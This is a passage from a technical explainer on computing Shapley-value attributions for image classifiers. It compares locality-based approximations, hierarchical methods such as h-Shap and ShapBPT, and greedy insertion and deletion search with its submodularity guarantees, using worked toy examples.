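| A (ear) | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| C (muzzle) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B (ear) | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| Sum | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

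Going from k = 0 to k = 1 corrects the muzzle's attribution but makes the ears' attributions less accurate. Each ear's attribution now includes half of its positive interaction with the muzzle, but still omits the larger negative interaction with the other ear.

The method fails when a decision depends on two distant objects. For example, a classifier might recognise a wedding only when both the bride, at the left edge of the photograph, and the groom, at the right edge, are visible. L-Shapley gives both of them zero until k is large enough to span the distance between them, and by then the calculation is too large to run. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2023), in *BSED*, raise a similar objection to methods that explain an object detector using only the area near the detected object, since important clues may lie a little further away.

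### Connected coalitions

The second method, C-Shapley, also leaves out coalitions whose pixels don't form one connected piece. It assumes that separate pieces don't interact, so the score of a disconnected coalition, measured from the blank image, is the sum of the scores of its pieces. The amount pixel i adds then depends only on the piece it joins.

Let U be a connected piece of u pixels that includes i, with c further pixels bordering it. In a random order, i completes exactly this piece if the other members of U come before it and all the bordering pixels come after it. The probability of this is

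$$\frac{(u-1)!\;c!}{(u+c)!}$$

Averaging i's contributions with these weights gives the Myerson value, which the economist Roger Myerson introduced for games played on a graph. Chen, Song and colleagues give the weight as 2/(u(u + 1)(u + 2)), which is the case c = 2. This is right for words in the middle of a sentence, where every phrase has one neighbour on each side, but not for images, where even a single pixel has four neighbours.

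Keeping only connected coalitions rules out a much larger share of them for text than for images. With k = 5, a word's neighbourhood has 1,024 coalitions that include the word, and only 36 of them are unbroken phrases. On a pixel grid with k = 1, no coalitions are ruled out, because any coalition that includes the central pixel is already connected. With k = 2, the grid has 4,096 coalitions that include the central pixel, and 1,057 of them are connected.

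For their image experiments, Chen, Song and colleagues reduced computation by scoring every square window of up to 4 × 4 pixels and fitting pixel values to those scores by weighted regression. This approximation needed at most four evaluations per pixel. They tested it on two networks, one trained to separate handwritten 3s from 8s and the other deer from horses. On 1,000 test images, masking the pixels that C-Shapley ranked highest reduced the log odds of the predicted class more than masking those chosen by random sampling, by a gradient map or by KernelSHAP, which fits a regression to randomly chosen coalitions. They left out L-Shapley because it would have needed nearly 16,000 evaluations per image.

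This test measures how good the ranking is, not how close the values are to exact Shapley values. The sampling methods also had only about four evaluations per pixel, so their estimates are very noisy. Under those conditions, an approximation can score better because it is smooth, even if its assumption is wrong.

The locality assumption failed in one of their text experiments. L-Shapley with k = 1 did poorly on a recurrent network that sorted questions by topic, and they suggest this was probably because the network relied on longer phrases.

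### When the error is small

Chen, Song and colleagues prove an error bound for the conditional value function when the score is the log probability of the model's output. The bound applies if pixel i lies in some region S inside the neighbourhood and is nearly independent of any set of pixels outside S. This must hold whichever other pixels of S are known, and whether or not the model's output is known.

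The remaining dependence is measured by the average absolute value of log(P(X, Y)/(P(X)P(Y))), which is zero only if X and Y are independent. If the dependence never exceeds ε, the expected error of L-Shapley is at most 4ε. The expected error of C-Shapley is at most 6ε if a similar condition also holds for pixels that don't touch the connected piece.

The condition is strict because it must hold whichever other pixels are known. This includes the case in which none are, so pixel i has to be nearly independent of distant pixels unconditionally. In a photograph of a clear sky, the colour of one pixel predicts the colour of another 50 steps away. Knowing the pixels in between might remove most of this dependence, but the theorem also requires near-independence when those pixels are unknown.

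The experiments also replaced missing pixels with a fixed average value, which the theorem doesn't cover. With a fixed baseline, the error is the sum of m(T)/|T| over the interactions that reach outside the neighbourhood. Whether these terms are small depends on the network, not on the statistics of photographs.

### Networks that are local by construction

For some networks, locality can be proved. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that process linked points, such as the atoms of a molecule. Each layer updates a point using only its direct neighbours, so after ℓ layers the result for a point depends only on the points within ℓ steps of it, which form its receptive field.

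If the network adds up or averages the results for all points and then applies a linear output layer, its score is a sum of parts that each depend on one receptive field. An interaction term m(T) can therefore be non-zero only if all of T fits inside a single receptive field. The GraphSHAP-IQ algorithm runs the network on only the coalitions that fit inside one, computes their interaction terms, and divides each term equally among the members of its coalition, which gives exact Shapley values. For one molecule with 30 atoms, it needed 7,693 network evaluations instead of about a billion.

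Muschalik and colleagues mention convolutional image networks as a possible extension. If each position of such a network's last layer depended on a 3 × 3 block of patches in a 14 × 14 grid, there would be 144 blocks with 512 coalitions each, so exact values would take at most 73,728 evaluations. L-Shapley would need far more, because a patch can share a block with any of the 24 patches around it, and a neighbourhood of 25 patches has 33 million coalitions.

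Most image classifiers don't meet these conditions. In a deep convolutional network, the receptive fields can cover most or all of the image, and a standard vision transformer lets every patch influence every other from the first layer. The output also has to be linear, which rules out probabilities. When Muschalik and colleagues replaced the linear output layer with a small non-linear network, interactions appeared between atoms that shared no receptive field, although the two models were about equally accurate.

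### Splitting the image into quadrants

In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022) restrict the form of the interactions instead of their range. Their method, h-Shap, relies on the multiple-instance assumption that the score is 1 if at least one relevant part of the image is visible and 0 otherwise. This suits a blood smear, for example, which counts as infected if it contains at least one infected cell.

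h-Shap divides the image into four quadrants and computes their exact Shapley values, which takes 16 evaluations. A quadrant with a value of zero contains nothing relevant, so h-Shap drops it. It then divides each remaining quadrant into four, masking everything outside that quadrant, and repeats the process down to a minimum cell size. Finally, it divides the credit equally among the relevant cells.

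If the assumption holds for the smallest cells, the result is exact. Each of the k relevant cells has a Shapley value of 1/k and the others have 0, as in the redundancy game. The number of evaluations is at most 16k log₄ n. For a 64 × 64 grid of cells, the limit is 96 evaluations with one relevant cell and 576 with six.

Teneggi and colleagues describe this as an exponential improvement, which is true compared with evaluating all 2ⁿ coalitions. But under the same assumption, single insertion also identifies every relevant cell, because a relevant cell scores 1 on its own, and it takes only 4,097 evaluations for this grid. Compared with single insertion, their method reduces the number of evaluations from n to k log n, which is still a large reduction when relevant cells are rare.

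Stopping at larger cells takes fewer evaluations but makes the map coarser. Teneggi and colleagues prove that if each of the smallest cells contains s pixels, the cosine similarity between the h-Shap map and the exact one is at least 1/√s. For cells of 16 pixels, this lower bound is only 0.25, though the similarity falls that low only when each highlighted cell contains just one relevant pixel.

They tested h-Shap on three tasks in which they knew what defined the label:

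| Task | Image size in pixels | Images explained | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a cross among the coloured shapes? | 100 × 120 | 300 with one cross, 300 with six | over 99% |
| Is there a malaria parasite at the trophozoite stage? | 1200 × 1600 | 112 | over 99% |
| Is there a green traffic light? | 960 × 1280 | 300 | about 95% |

The h-Shap experiments measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a map covers most of the true object and little else. On all three tasks, h-Shap scored higher than the other Shapley-based methods and ran 10 to 100 times faster. Only Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from a network's internal activations and gradients, was faster, and it was less accurate. The tasks were chosen to fit the assumption, so the results don't show how well h-Shap works on ordinary photographs.

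The method failed on the blood smears when the smallest grid cells were 5 × 5 pixels, because no single cell of that size shows enough of a parasite for the network to recognise it. An object that crosses the boundary between quadrants can cause the same problem, and Teneggi and colleagues suggest shifting the grid several times and averaging the maps.

Shifting the grid doesn't help with the wedding photograph. At the first split, the bride's quadrant and the groom's quadrant each get a Shapley value of 1/2. But to divide the bride's quadrant further, h-Shap masks everything outside it, and without the groom all 16 scores are zero. The same happens in the groom's quadrant, so the search ends without finding any relevant cells.

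### Patches and superpixels as players

A simpler way to reduce the computation is to merge pixels into patches or superpixels and treat each one as a player, as in the exact calculations with 9 to 16 players described earlier. This avoids assuming that distant regions are independent, but it changes the quantity being computed, because the Shapley value of a merged group can differ from the sum of its pixels' values.

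*The Shapley Group Value* (Flores, Molina and Tejada, 2014) studies this difference in general games. It defines a group's value as the Shapley value of a single player that replaces the group. If a payoff of 1 requires all n players, each gets 1/n, so c of them get c/n in total. After those c players merge into one, n − c + 1 interchangeable players remain, and the merged player gets 1/(n − c + 1).

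When the whole image is divided into groups, an interaction among the players in T becomes an interaction among the groups that T touches. If T touches g groups, each gets 1/g of it:

$$\text{value of group }G=\sum_{T\cap G\neq\varnothing}\frac{m(T)}{g},\qquad \text{sum of its members' values}=\sum_{T\cap G\neq\varnothing}\frac{|T\cap G|}{|T|}\,m(T)$$

The two formulas agree for a pair of pixels. Under both, G gets the whole term if it contains both pixels and half if it contains only one. Merging therefore doesn't change G's attribution if all interactions are at most pairwise. A theorem in *groupShapley* (2021) implies that the same is true if each group adds the same amount regardless of which other groups are visible.

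Three-way interactions can break the equality. In the version of the cat image with a full score of 0.95, the three-way term is 0.15 and the ears have Shapley values of 0.35 each, or 0.70 together. Merged into a single player, they get 0.675, because they receive half of the three-way term instead of two thirds.

The error can be much larger when groups differ in size. Suppose part of the score appears only when the whole image is visible, like the penalty for grey squares in the previous section. A segmentation algorithm merges 100 of the 196 patches into one superpixel of sky and divides the rest into nine smaller superpixels. Each of the ten superpixels gets a tenth of that part of the score, although the sky patches would have received 51% of it as separate players. A regular grid of equal squares avoids this error because each square gets the share its pixels would have had.

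Merging pixels into patches also loses detail. Kuroki and Yamasaki mask whole patches because changing one pixel hardly affects a detector's output, and they divide each patch's credit equally among its pixels. If one part of a patch adds 0.2 to the output and another subtracts 0.2, the whole patch may look irrelevant.

### Regions that can be split again

*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) arranges the image as a tree in which each region splits into two smaller ones, down to single pixels. It starts with large regions and divides only those that seem important. To divide credit within a region, it treats the other half of each earlier split as a unit that is either entirely visible or entirely masked. The result is an Owen value, Guillermo Owen's adaptation of the Shapley value to players organised in blocks.

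Each split takes two evaluations for every combination of visible and masked regions around it. Dividing the image evenly into 16 regions takes 172 evaluations, compared with 65,536 for exact Shapley values. The number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of regions, so 256 regions take 43,692. ShapBPT stays within a limit of 100 to 1,000 evaluations by next splitting the region with the largest total credit, so it may never split a region where positive and negative parts cancel.

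This method can handle the wedding photograph. If the first split separates the couple, ShapBPT evaluates the bride's half once with the groom's half masked and once with it visible. When the groom is visible, hiding the bride changes the score, so the search can find her.

Assuming that only nearby pixels interact gives the wrong credit for a photograph of three equally recognisable sheep, one on the left and two on the right, if any one sheep is enough for the full score. The exact Shapley value of each sheep is 1/3. If the first split separates left from right, the Owen value is 1/2 for the sheep on the left and 1/4 for each of the others. This is because the calculation of the left sheep's share always shows or hides the two on the right together, so they count as a single player.

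Earlier methods of this type cut regions in half along straight lines. Rashid and colleagues start from single pixels and build the tree upwards, merging neighbouring regions of similar colour first, so the splits tend to follow the outlines of objects. Across seven experiments, including one that explained ResNet50's predictions on 574 ImageNet photographs, their method generally gave better insertion and deletion areas and matched the object's outline more closely than straight cuts or LIME's fixed superpixels. On the ResNet50 photographs, however, straight cuts had a slightly better insertion area. In a test on 100 images, leaving colour out of the merging rule reduced the best overlap with the object by 24%.

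In one study, 20 graduate students each ranked four kinds of map for four images. They put ShapBPT first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM first in 33%, and straight cuts first in 6%. The preference for ShapBPT over Grad-CAM was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.079).

When a map follows an object's outline, the outline comes from the colours in the photograph, not from the network, even if it makes the map look convincing. Exact Shapley values are known for one model in the experiments, an artificial one that returns the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible. On that model, ShapBPT did better than straight cuts at every budget. But the model is additive, so the test measures how quickly the tree isolates an object and can't reveal errors in dividing up interactions. Rashid and colleagues didn't compare their values with exact Shapley values for the real networks.

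## What does greedy selection compute, and how does it differ from Shapley credit?

Someone who only wants a few patches that are enough for a prediction can search for them directly, without computing every patch's share of the score. Testing every set would take far too long, because 196 patches form about 47 trillion sets of eight, and the general problem is NP-hard. A greedy search builds the set one patch at a time and never removes a patch it has added.

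Greedy insertion starts from the fully masked image. At each step it runs the model once for each remaining patch, with that patch added to those already visible, and keeps the patch that gives the highest score. Greedy deletion starts from the full image and at each step hides the patch whose removal leaves the lowest score.

The first step tests n patches, the second n − 1, and so on. Choosing the first k patches therefore takes

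$$n+(n-1)+\dots+(n-k+1)=kn-\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

evaluations, and ordering all n takes n(n + 1)/2.

| Ranking | Evaluations | 196 patches | 784 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | n | 196 | 784 |
| Greedy, first eight players | 8n − 28 | 1,540 | 6,244 |
| Greedy, full order | n(n + 1)/2 | 19,306 | 307,720 |

The number of evaluations needed for a full greedy order grows quadratically with the number of pixels, so four times as many pixels take about 16 times as many evaluations. Some accounts describe greedy search as linear, which is true if k is fixed in advance or if the analyst scores each pixel once and never rescores it, as in the one-pass ranking.

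Batching can make the number of forward passes look linear in n. In *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024) run all the candidates at each step as one batch and count that batch as one forward pass, so they count n passes for a full ordering. This is faster on a GPU with enough memory, but the network still processes 19,306 masked images.

### Greedy search on the cat image

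Here is greedy insertion on the three-patch image, where A and B are the ears and C is the muzzle:

| Already visible | Score with A added | Score with B added | Score with C added | Choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | A | 0.4 |
| A | – | 0.5 | 0.6 | C | 0.2 |
| A, C | – | 0.8 | – | B | 0.2 |

The ears tie at the first step, and A wins alphabetically. C then beats B, which mostly repeats A's evidence.

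Greedy insertion chooses the better pair of patches here. Its first two score 0.6 together, which no other pair exceeds, while the top two by Shapley value, the ears A and B, score only 0.5. But the Shapley value divides the credit better, giving each ear 0.3. Although the greedy gains add up to the full 0.8, they give A 0.4 and B 0.2 even though the ears are interchangeable, and breaking the tie the other way would swap those shares.

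The gains are those of a single order, A, C, B, whereas the Shapley value averages over all six. The interaction terms show where the difference comes from. Instead of splitting each term equally, as the Shapley value does, greedy selection gives it in full to whichever member of the group arrives last:

$$\text{gain}_i=\sum_{\substack{T\ni i\\ i\text{ last in }T}} m(T)$$

Greedy selection picks B last, so B receives the whole −0.3 penalty for repeating A, as well as the +0.1 it shares with the muzzle, for a total of 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.2. The distortion is much larger when many patches carry the same evidence. If any one of 20 patches of a zebra's flank is enough for the full score, the first one chosen gets 1 and the other 19 get 0. These gains identify a patch that is enough by itself, but a heatmap of them would leave nearly all of the flank blank.

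Yamauchi and colleagues turn credit along a single order into a formal index, the π\*-index. It uses the insertion order with the largest sum of scores over all steps, and credits each patch with the gain in score when it is inserted. They approximate this order with greedy search, which is not guaranteed to find it, though it does for the cat image. The credits add up to v(N) − v(∅), and a null player gets zero, but Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that symmetry no longer holds.

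They also claim linearity, but their proof keeps the order fixed when it adds two scores, and the best order can change. Suppose that in one model patch A alone scores 1, B alone scores 0.9, and both together score 1. The best order is A, B, and A gets all the credit. In a second model, only B matters and is worth 1. Adding the credits from the two models gives each patch 1. But in the combined model B alone scores 1.9 and A alone scores 1, so B comes first and gets 1.9, leaving A with 0.1.

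### Where a greedy search goes wrong

Greedy deletion is meant to lower the score quickly, but on the cat image it does this worse than the Shapley ranking, with a deletion area of 0.43 against 0.37 (lower is better). Its first step follows the single-deletion ranking, so it hides the muzzle. Hiding an ear next leaves a score of 0.4, whereas hiding both ears as the first two regions would have left 0.1.

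No order is best at both steps, because the best single patch to hide is the muzzle and the best pair is the two ears. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, show that one ranking gives the best set of every size if the best sets are nested, meaning each contains the next smaller one. Additive value functions meet this condition. Møller and colleagues consider the condition unrealistic for many real models, but point out that anyone who presents a single importance map implicitly assumes it.

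Greedy insertion has trouble with patches that raise the score only when they appear together. If the bride and the groom in the wedding photograph each fill one patch, no patch raises the score alone, so all 196 candidates tie at the first step. The search adds patches arbitrarily until it includes one of the couple, then adds the other at the next step. Greedy deletion avoids this problem because hiding either of them destroys the prediction at the first step.

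Testing patches in pairs solves both problems. For the cat image, greedy deletion in pairs hides the two ears together, and for the wedding photograph, greedy insertion in pairs selects the couple in its first step. But with 196 patches, the first step takes 19,110 evaluations, about as many as greedily ordering all of them one at a time.

### A Shapley value plus an interaction

Sumiyasu and colleagues call their method MoXI, for "Model eXplanation by Interactions", but the algorithm is greedy insertion and deletion as described above. What they add is a game-theoretic reading of each step. If S is the set already chosen, greedy insertion picks the patch b with the largest gain, and this gain splits into two parts:

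$$v(S\cup\{b\})-v(S)=\underbrace{v(\{b\})-v(\varnothing)}_{\text{effect of }b\text{ alone}}+\underbrace{v(S\cup\{b\})-v(S)-v(\{b\})+v(\varnothing)}_{\text{interaction of }b\text{ with }S}$$

The first part is the single-insertion score, which Sumiyasu and colleagues call the "self-context" Shapley value because b is the only player in the game. The second part is the pairwise interaction between b and the whole set S, treated as one player. In the cat image, after greedy insertion has chosen A (the ear), B's gain is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and C's is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The first number in each sum is the region's score alone, and the second is its interaction with A. Greedy insertion picks C (the muzzle) next, despite its low score alone, because it adds to what the ear provides. A similar split works for deletion, with the effects measured from the full image.

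The equation holds for every value function, so it can't show that greedy search finds good sets. Nor does it provide a faster way to compute ordinary Shapley values. Sumiyasu and colleagues present the reduction from exponential to quadratic computation as one for their own task, and it comes from solving a different problem. The equation does explain why collecting the patches with the highest individual scores can produce a redundant set.

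Greedy search selects pixels in the same order whether the score is the probability of the class or the log odds, because it only compares scores within each step. This is a practical advantage over Shapley values, which can rank the pixels differently on the two scales.

### Images with repeated digits

To test whether the interaction part matters, Sumiyasu and colleagues arranged four handwritten MNIST digits in a 2 × 2 grid and trained a ResNet-18 to predict the sum of the distinct digits. An image showing 9, 9, 3 and 2 has the label 14, because the second 9 doesn't count.

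Suppose an image contains two 9s, a 3 and a 2, and the score is the sum of the distinct digits visible. Greedy insertion reveals 9, 3 and 2, reaching 14 with three patches. A one-pass ranking and the Shapley ranking both start with the two 9s and reach only 12 with three patches. The 9s split their Shapley credit, but each still gets 4.5, more than the 3 or the 2. Splitting the credit helps in some images. If the 3 were a 5, the Shapley ranking would put it above both 9s and start with a 5 and a 9, the same pair that greedy search finds.

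On 10,000 test images, the network was more accurate with the greedy order than with either of the other orders when two or three of the four digits were visible. But every test image contained its largest digit twice, which Sumiyasu and colleagues describe as the case where using interactions helps most. Only about half of images with four random digits contain any repeated digit.

### The ImageNet comparison

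Their main experiment used ViT-T, a small vision transformer, and 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly, one from each class. They divided each photograph into 14 × 14 patches. A vision transformer can process an image with patches left out, so they didn't need a baseline colour. They estimated the Shapley values from 200 random samples. Attention rollout, one of the methods they compared, combines a transformer's attention weights across its layers.

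| Patches chosen by | Accuracy with 4% of patches visible |
|---|---|
| Greedy insertion | 90% |
| Estimated Shapley values | 25% |
| Attention rollout | 4% |
| Grad-CAM | 2% |

Four per cent is about eight patches. For deletion, hiding the first 10% of patches in the greedy order reduced accuracy to 16%, while the attention rollout and Grad-CAM orders left it at about 79%. The pattern was similar for another transformer, DeiT-T, and for ResNet-18. The greedy deletion order also reduced accuracy faster than the other orders when Sumiyasu and colleagues added noise or fog to the patches instead of removing them, so the result doesn't depend on one way of hiding a patch.

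They also tested a version without the interaction part, which for insertion is the one-pass ranking by single-insertion score. Its accuracy rose faster than that of Grad-CAM and attention rollout but more slowly than that of greedy insertion. They report these results only as curves. The comparison with greedy insertion is the cleanest test of whether rescoring helps, because both rankings start with the same patch and use exact scores, and they differ only in whether patches are scored with the earlier choices already visible. For the first eight patches, rescoring takes 1,540 evaluations instead of 196.

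The gap between 90% and 25% is harder to interpret. Some of it may be noise, because each Shapley value is an estimate from 200 samples and the values of 196 patches can lie close together. Some of it would probably remain with exact values, since the Shapley value gives similar patches similar credit, and its top eight patches may all contain the same evidence. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. It measures how well each ranking finds a small sufficient set, which greedy insertion searches for but the Shapley value wasn't designed to find. It therefore can't show that the Shapley values are wrong as shares of the credit, or that the greedy gains are right.

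Greedy search also benefited from using a separate order for each curve, while the other methods had to use one order for both. On the cat image, for example, no single order does best on both curves.

A single ranking can be optimised for both insertion and deletion. Møller and colleagues train a second network to predict such a ranking, using randomly chosen set sizes and three kinds of masking. Across four ImageNet classifiers, its insertion area exceeded its deletion area by 0.494 on average, compared with 0.422 for RISE, and it ran about 3,000 times faster than RISE. However, it came only fifth on one of the four, VGG16, and they didn't compare it with greedy search. The figures also depend on the masking. On the ConvNeXt classifier, the difference was 0.466 when they replaced hidden pixels with zeros and 0.261 when they blurred them.

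A model can classify images accurately from eight patches and still have low confidence, because with a thousand classes the correct one can rank first with a very low probability. Sumiyasu and colleagues found that if the search stops as soon as the classification is correct, adding more patches can make the prediction switch between classes. Their code lets the user set a minimum confidence to prevent this.

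### Why greedy search ran 30 times faster

Sumiyasu and colleagues averaged the running times over 100 photographs on one GPU:

| Method | Stops when | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | it has scored every patch | 0.02 s |
| Grad-CAM | it has scored every patch | 0.15 s |
| Greedy insertion | the classification is correct | 0.60 s |
| Greedy deletion | the classification is wrong | 1.34 s |
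| Shapley values, 200 samples | it has scored every patch | 17.9 s |

Greedy insertion was about 30 times faster than Shapley sampling, but it typically ranked only a few patches. The median search stopped after six steps for insertion (1,161 evaluations) and ten for deletion (1,915). Ranking every patch takes 19,306 evaluations, about 17 times as many as six steps. At the same speed, that would take roughly 10 seconds, less than twice as fast as sampling. Early stopping is reasonable if the goal is a small sufficient set, but it doesn't give a value for every patch.

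### Greedy search for object detectors

Yamauchi and colleagues extended the method to object detectors and let it add or hide several patches at each step. Their score for a masked image combines the overlap between boxes with the similarity of the class probabilities. They compared the method with six heatmap methods on two detectors, DETR and Faster R-CNN, and two photograph datasets, COCO and PASCAL VOC. The table gives the average insertion area over 1,000 detections in each case. SSGrad-CAM++, a version of Grad-CAM adapted to detectors, was always the best of the six heatmap methods.

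| Detector and photographs | Best heatmap | Greedy, one patch at a time | Greedy, two at a time | Greedy, three at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, COCO | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.906 | 0.909 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0.900 | 0.912 | 0.918 | 0.922 |
| DETR, PASCAL VOC | 0.813 | 0.841 | 0.835 | 0.838 |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC | 0.890 | 0.827 | 0.841 | 0.850 |

Greedy deletion also beat every heatmap in all four cases. For DETR on COCO, it reduced the deletion area from 0.114 to 0.053. But in the last row of the table, a heatmap made without searching for good sets did better than greedy insertion, even when the search added three patches at a time. For DETR on PASCAL VOC, adding one patch at a time worked better than adding larger groups.

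Groups help most when single patches reveal too little. With almost nothing visible, a detector may respond almost identically to every candidate, a milder version of the tie in the wedding photograph. In a photograph of a mug, the one-patch search missed the rim and handle in its early steps, while searches with two or three patches found them sooner. The gain was also larger for 200 detections in which DETR had named the wrong class, where the insertion area rose from 0.707 with single patches to 0.738 with groups of three. The best heatmap scored 0.647.

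For a 16 × 16 grid, one of the sizes Yamauchi and colleagues used, the first step of a full search would involve 32,640 pairs or about 2.8 million groups of three. They therefore combined only the 30 patches with the best individual scores, which leaves 435 pairs, and went back to single patches after choosing the first tenth of the image. For pairs, these two changes reduced the average time per detection from 768 seconds to 96 and hardly changed either area. But the shortlist brings back part of the original weakness, because it could easily leave out the bride and the groom, neither of whom scores anything alone.

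In a test on 100 DETR detections, the one-patch search did better on both curves than Shapley values estimated from 200 samples. Like the ImageNet comparison, this test measures the quality of a ranking. Yamauchi and colleagues state that approximating Shapley values is not their goal.

Greedy deletion did worse than D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors, on their detector that relied on square markers. D-RISE had a lower deletion area, which is better, for all seven classes tested, such as 0.014 against 0.034 for aeroplanes. Yamauchi and colleagues explain that hiding either the marker or the object is enough to lose the detection, so a map that highlights only the marker gets a low deletion area. The same maps did poorly on insertion, because the detector needs both the marker and the object. For aeroplanes, D-RISE scored 0.680 on insertion and greedy search scored 0.891.

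## What guarantees does greedy search have, and can it run in linear time?

Greedy insertion has a guarantee when the value function is monotone and submodular. Monotone means that revealing a patch never lowers the score. Submodular means that a patch never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. If S is part of S′ and patch i is in neither, then

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\;\ge\;v(S'\cup\{i\})-v(S')$$

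George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that for such functions, with v(∅) = 0, the first k patches that greedy insertion picks reach at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the score of the best k patches.

The proof looks at how much of the gap to the best score each step closes. Let O be the best set of k patches and S the set that greedy search has so far. Revealing all of O on top of S would bring the score to at least v(O), because revealing patches never lowers it. By submodularity, the patches of O would add at least as much in total if the search added each of them to S separately. So at least one of them closes 1/k of the gap v(O) − v(S) by itself. Greedy search takes the largest gain available, so it also closes at least 1/k of the gap. After k steps the remaining gap is at most

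$$\Bigl(1-\frac1k\Bigr)^{k} v(O)\;\le\;\frac{v(O)}{e}$$

For two patches the guarantee is 75%, for eight it is 66%, and it falls towards 63% as k grows.

When choosing two patches, greedy search can end up with only 75% of the best possible score. Suppose the score is the share of a bird's eight kinds of feather marking that are visible. Patch P shows four of them, Q shows the other four, and R shows two of P's and two of Q's, so each patch alone scores 50%. If the search breaks the tie by choosing R, its next patch adds only two markings, for a score of 75%, while P and Q together would have shown all eight.

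The theorem doesn't cover the three-patch cat image, because an ear adds 0.4 on its own and 0.5 once the muzzle is visible. Greedy search still finds the best pair of patches in that image.

### When the score needs several patches at once

Weak submodularity relaxes the condition. It allows patches to add more together than separately, but limits how much more. The limit is a number γ, the largest for which

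$$\sum_{j\in T}\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]\;\ge\;\gamma\,\bigl[v(S\cup T)-v(S)\bigr]$$

holds for every visible set S and every group T of up to k other patches. For a submodular function γ is at least 1. If it is smaller, greedy search still closes at least γ/k of the gap at each step, and the guarantee becomes 1 − e^(−γ).

For choosing two patches of the cat image, γ is 0.75 because, with ear A visible, ear B alone adds 0.1 and the muzzle alone adds 0.2, but together they add 0.4. Greedy search is then guaranteed to reach at least 53% of the best pair's score. For a real network, nobody can compute γ by checking every S and T, since there are exponentially many.

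In the wedding photograph, where the score needs both the bride and the groom, γ and the guarantee are both zero. Greedy search does much worse with larger groups than with pairs. Suppose the score stays at 0 until ten particular patches out of 196 are all visible. Every gain is zero until nine of the ten are visible, so the order up to that point is arbitrary. With random tie-breaking, revealing nine of them takes about 161 steps on average. A real network rarely returns exact ties, but the small differences between its scores may be unrelated to the ten patches.

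### Attribution methods that relied on the theorem

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, presented attribution as a submodular selection problem. Their method ranks the patches of an image with an existing heatmap, merges patches of similar rank into regions (25 in their main experiments), and runs greedy insertion on the regions. The search maximises the sum of four scores:

| Part | What it rewards |
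|---|---|
| Confidence | low uncertainty about the visible regions, according to a network trained to estimate its own uncertainty |
| Effectiveness | regions whose features differ from those of the other chosen regions |
| Consistency | visible regions whose combined features resemble the target's |
| Collaboration | a remainder that no longer resembles the target once the chosen regions are hidden |

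Two lemmas in the paper state that this sum is submodular and monotone, and the 63% guarantee follows from them. But both lemmas assume that the added region contributes to the interpretation, while the theorem needs the inequalities to hold for every region, including distracting ones. The effectiveness part isn't monotone by itself. It adds up each chosen region's distance to the most similar other chosen region. Two regions with unrelated features, at distance 1, score 1 + 1 = 2. Adding an exact copy of one of them lowers the total to 1, because the two copies score 0 each and the other region still scores 1.

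Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) developed the method into LiMA in *Less is More*, a follow-up with the same main title. They too introduced it as submodular selection, but in the revised text they state that the objective is not submodular, and note that complementary regions can add more together than separately and that distracting regions can lower the score. They now justify the search by its experimental results. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use LiMA's search in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* to train classifiers to rely on the same evidence when an image is flipped or rotated, and they don't rely on the guarantee either.

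LiMA also reduces the computation by building the ranking from both ends. Each scan picks the best remaining region for the top of the list and identifies the eight lowest-scoring regions, one of which the search chooses for the bottom. For 49 regions, this means scoring 805 candidate sets instead of 1,225. By the same count, 196 regions would take 10,470 instead of 19,306. The number of candidate sets still grows quadratically with the number of regions, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

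### Why the two-sided score isn't submodular

Consistency and collaboration together reward a set of regions both for restoring the prediction when shown and for destroying it when hidden. The simplest score of this kind is

$$F(S)=v(S)+v(N)-v(N\setminus S)$$

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, prove that this two-sided score can be submodular only if it is additive. Their proof starts from an identity. Adding F(S) to the F of everything outside S cancels all the terms except v(N):

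$$F(S)+F(N\setminus S)=2\,v(N)$$

Because of the identity, patch i adds exactly as much to S as it adds to the set of all the other patches outside S. For example, its gain is the same whether the search adds it first or last. If F were submodular, this gain could only fall or stay level as S grew. But the set of other patches outside S would shrink at the same time, so the gain could also only rise or stay level. Each patch's gain would therefore be constant, making F additive. The theorem would then apply, but it would be unnecessary because a single pass already gives the best order.

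This proof requires equal weights on the two halves of the score. LiMA gives consistency a weight of 20 and collaboration a weight of 5, and adds two terms with very small weights. If the half computed by showing regions has the larger weight, a two-sided score can be submodular without being additive, but only if v is submodular.

Gu and colleagues argue that v isn't submodular for real vision models either, because some regions repeat one another's evidence and others depend on one another. They also describe a test that requires no extra model runs. For a monotone submodular function, the gains along a greedy order never increase, so a greedy curve that gets steeper rules out submodularity. They plotted curves for two object detectors on the same image. The curve for Grounding DINO mostly flattened, while the curve for Florence-2 got steeper. A curve that never gets steeper doesn't prove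 submodularity, however. The score for the cat image isn't submodular, yet its greedy gains are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2.

### What the two-sided score rewards

A further calculation, which is not in Gu and colleagues' paper, connects the two-sided score to the Shapley value. Write v as a sum of interaction terms, with v(∅) = 0. Showing S collects every term whose patches all lie in S. Hiding S destroys every term with at least one patch in S. F therefore counts a single-patch term twice if the patch is in S. It counts a pairwise term twice if both patches are in S and once if only one is. If v has no interactions among three or more patches, this gives

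$$F(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\Bigl(2\,m(\{i\})+\sum_{j\neq i}m(\{i,j\})\Bigr)=2\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i$$

The cat image has only pairwise interactions, so the equation is exact:

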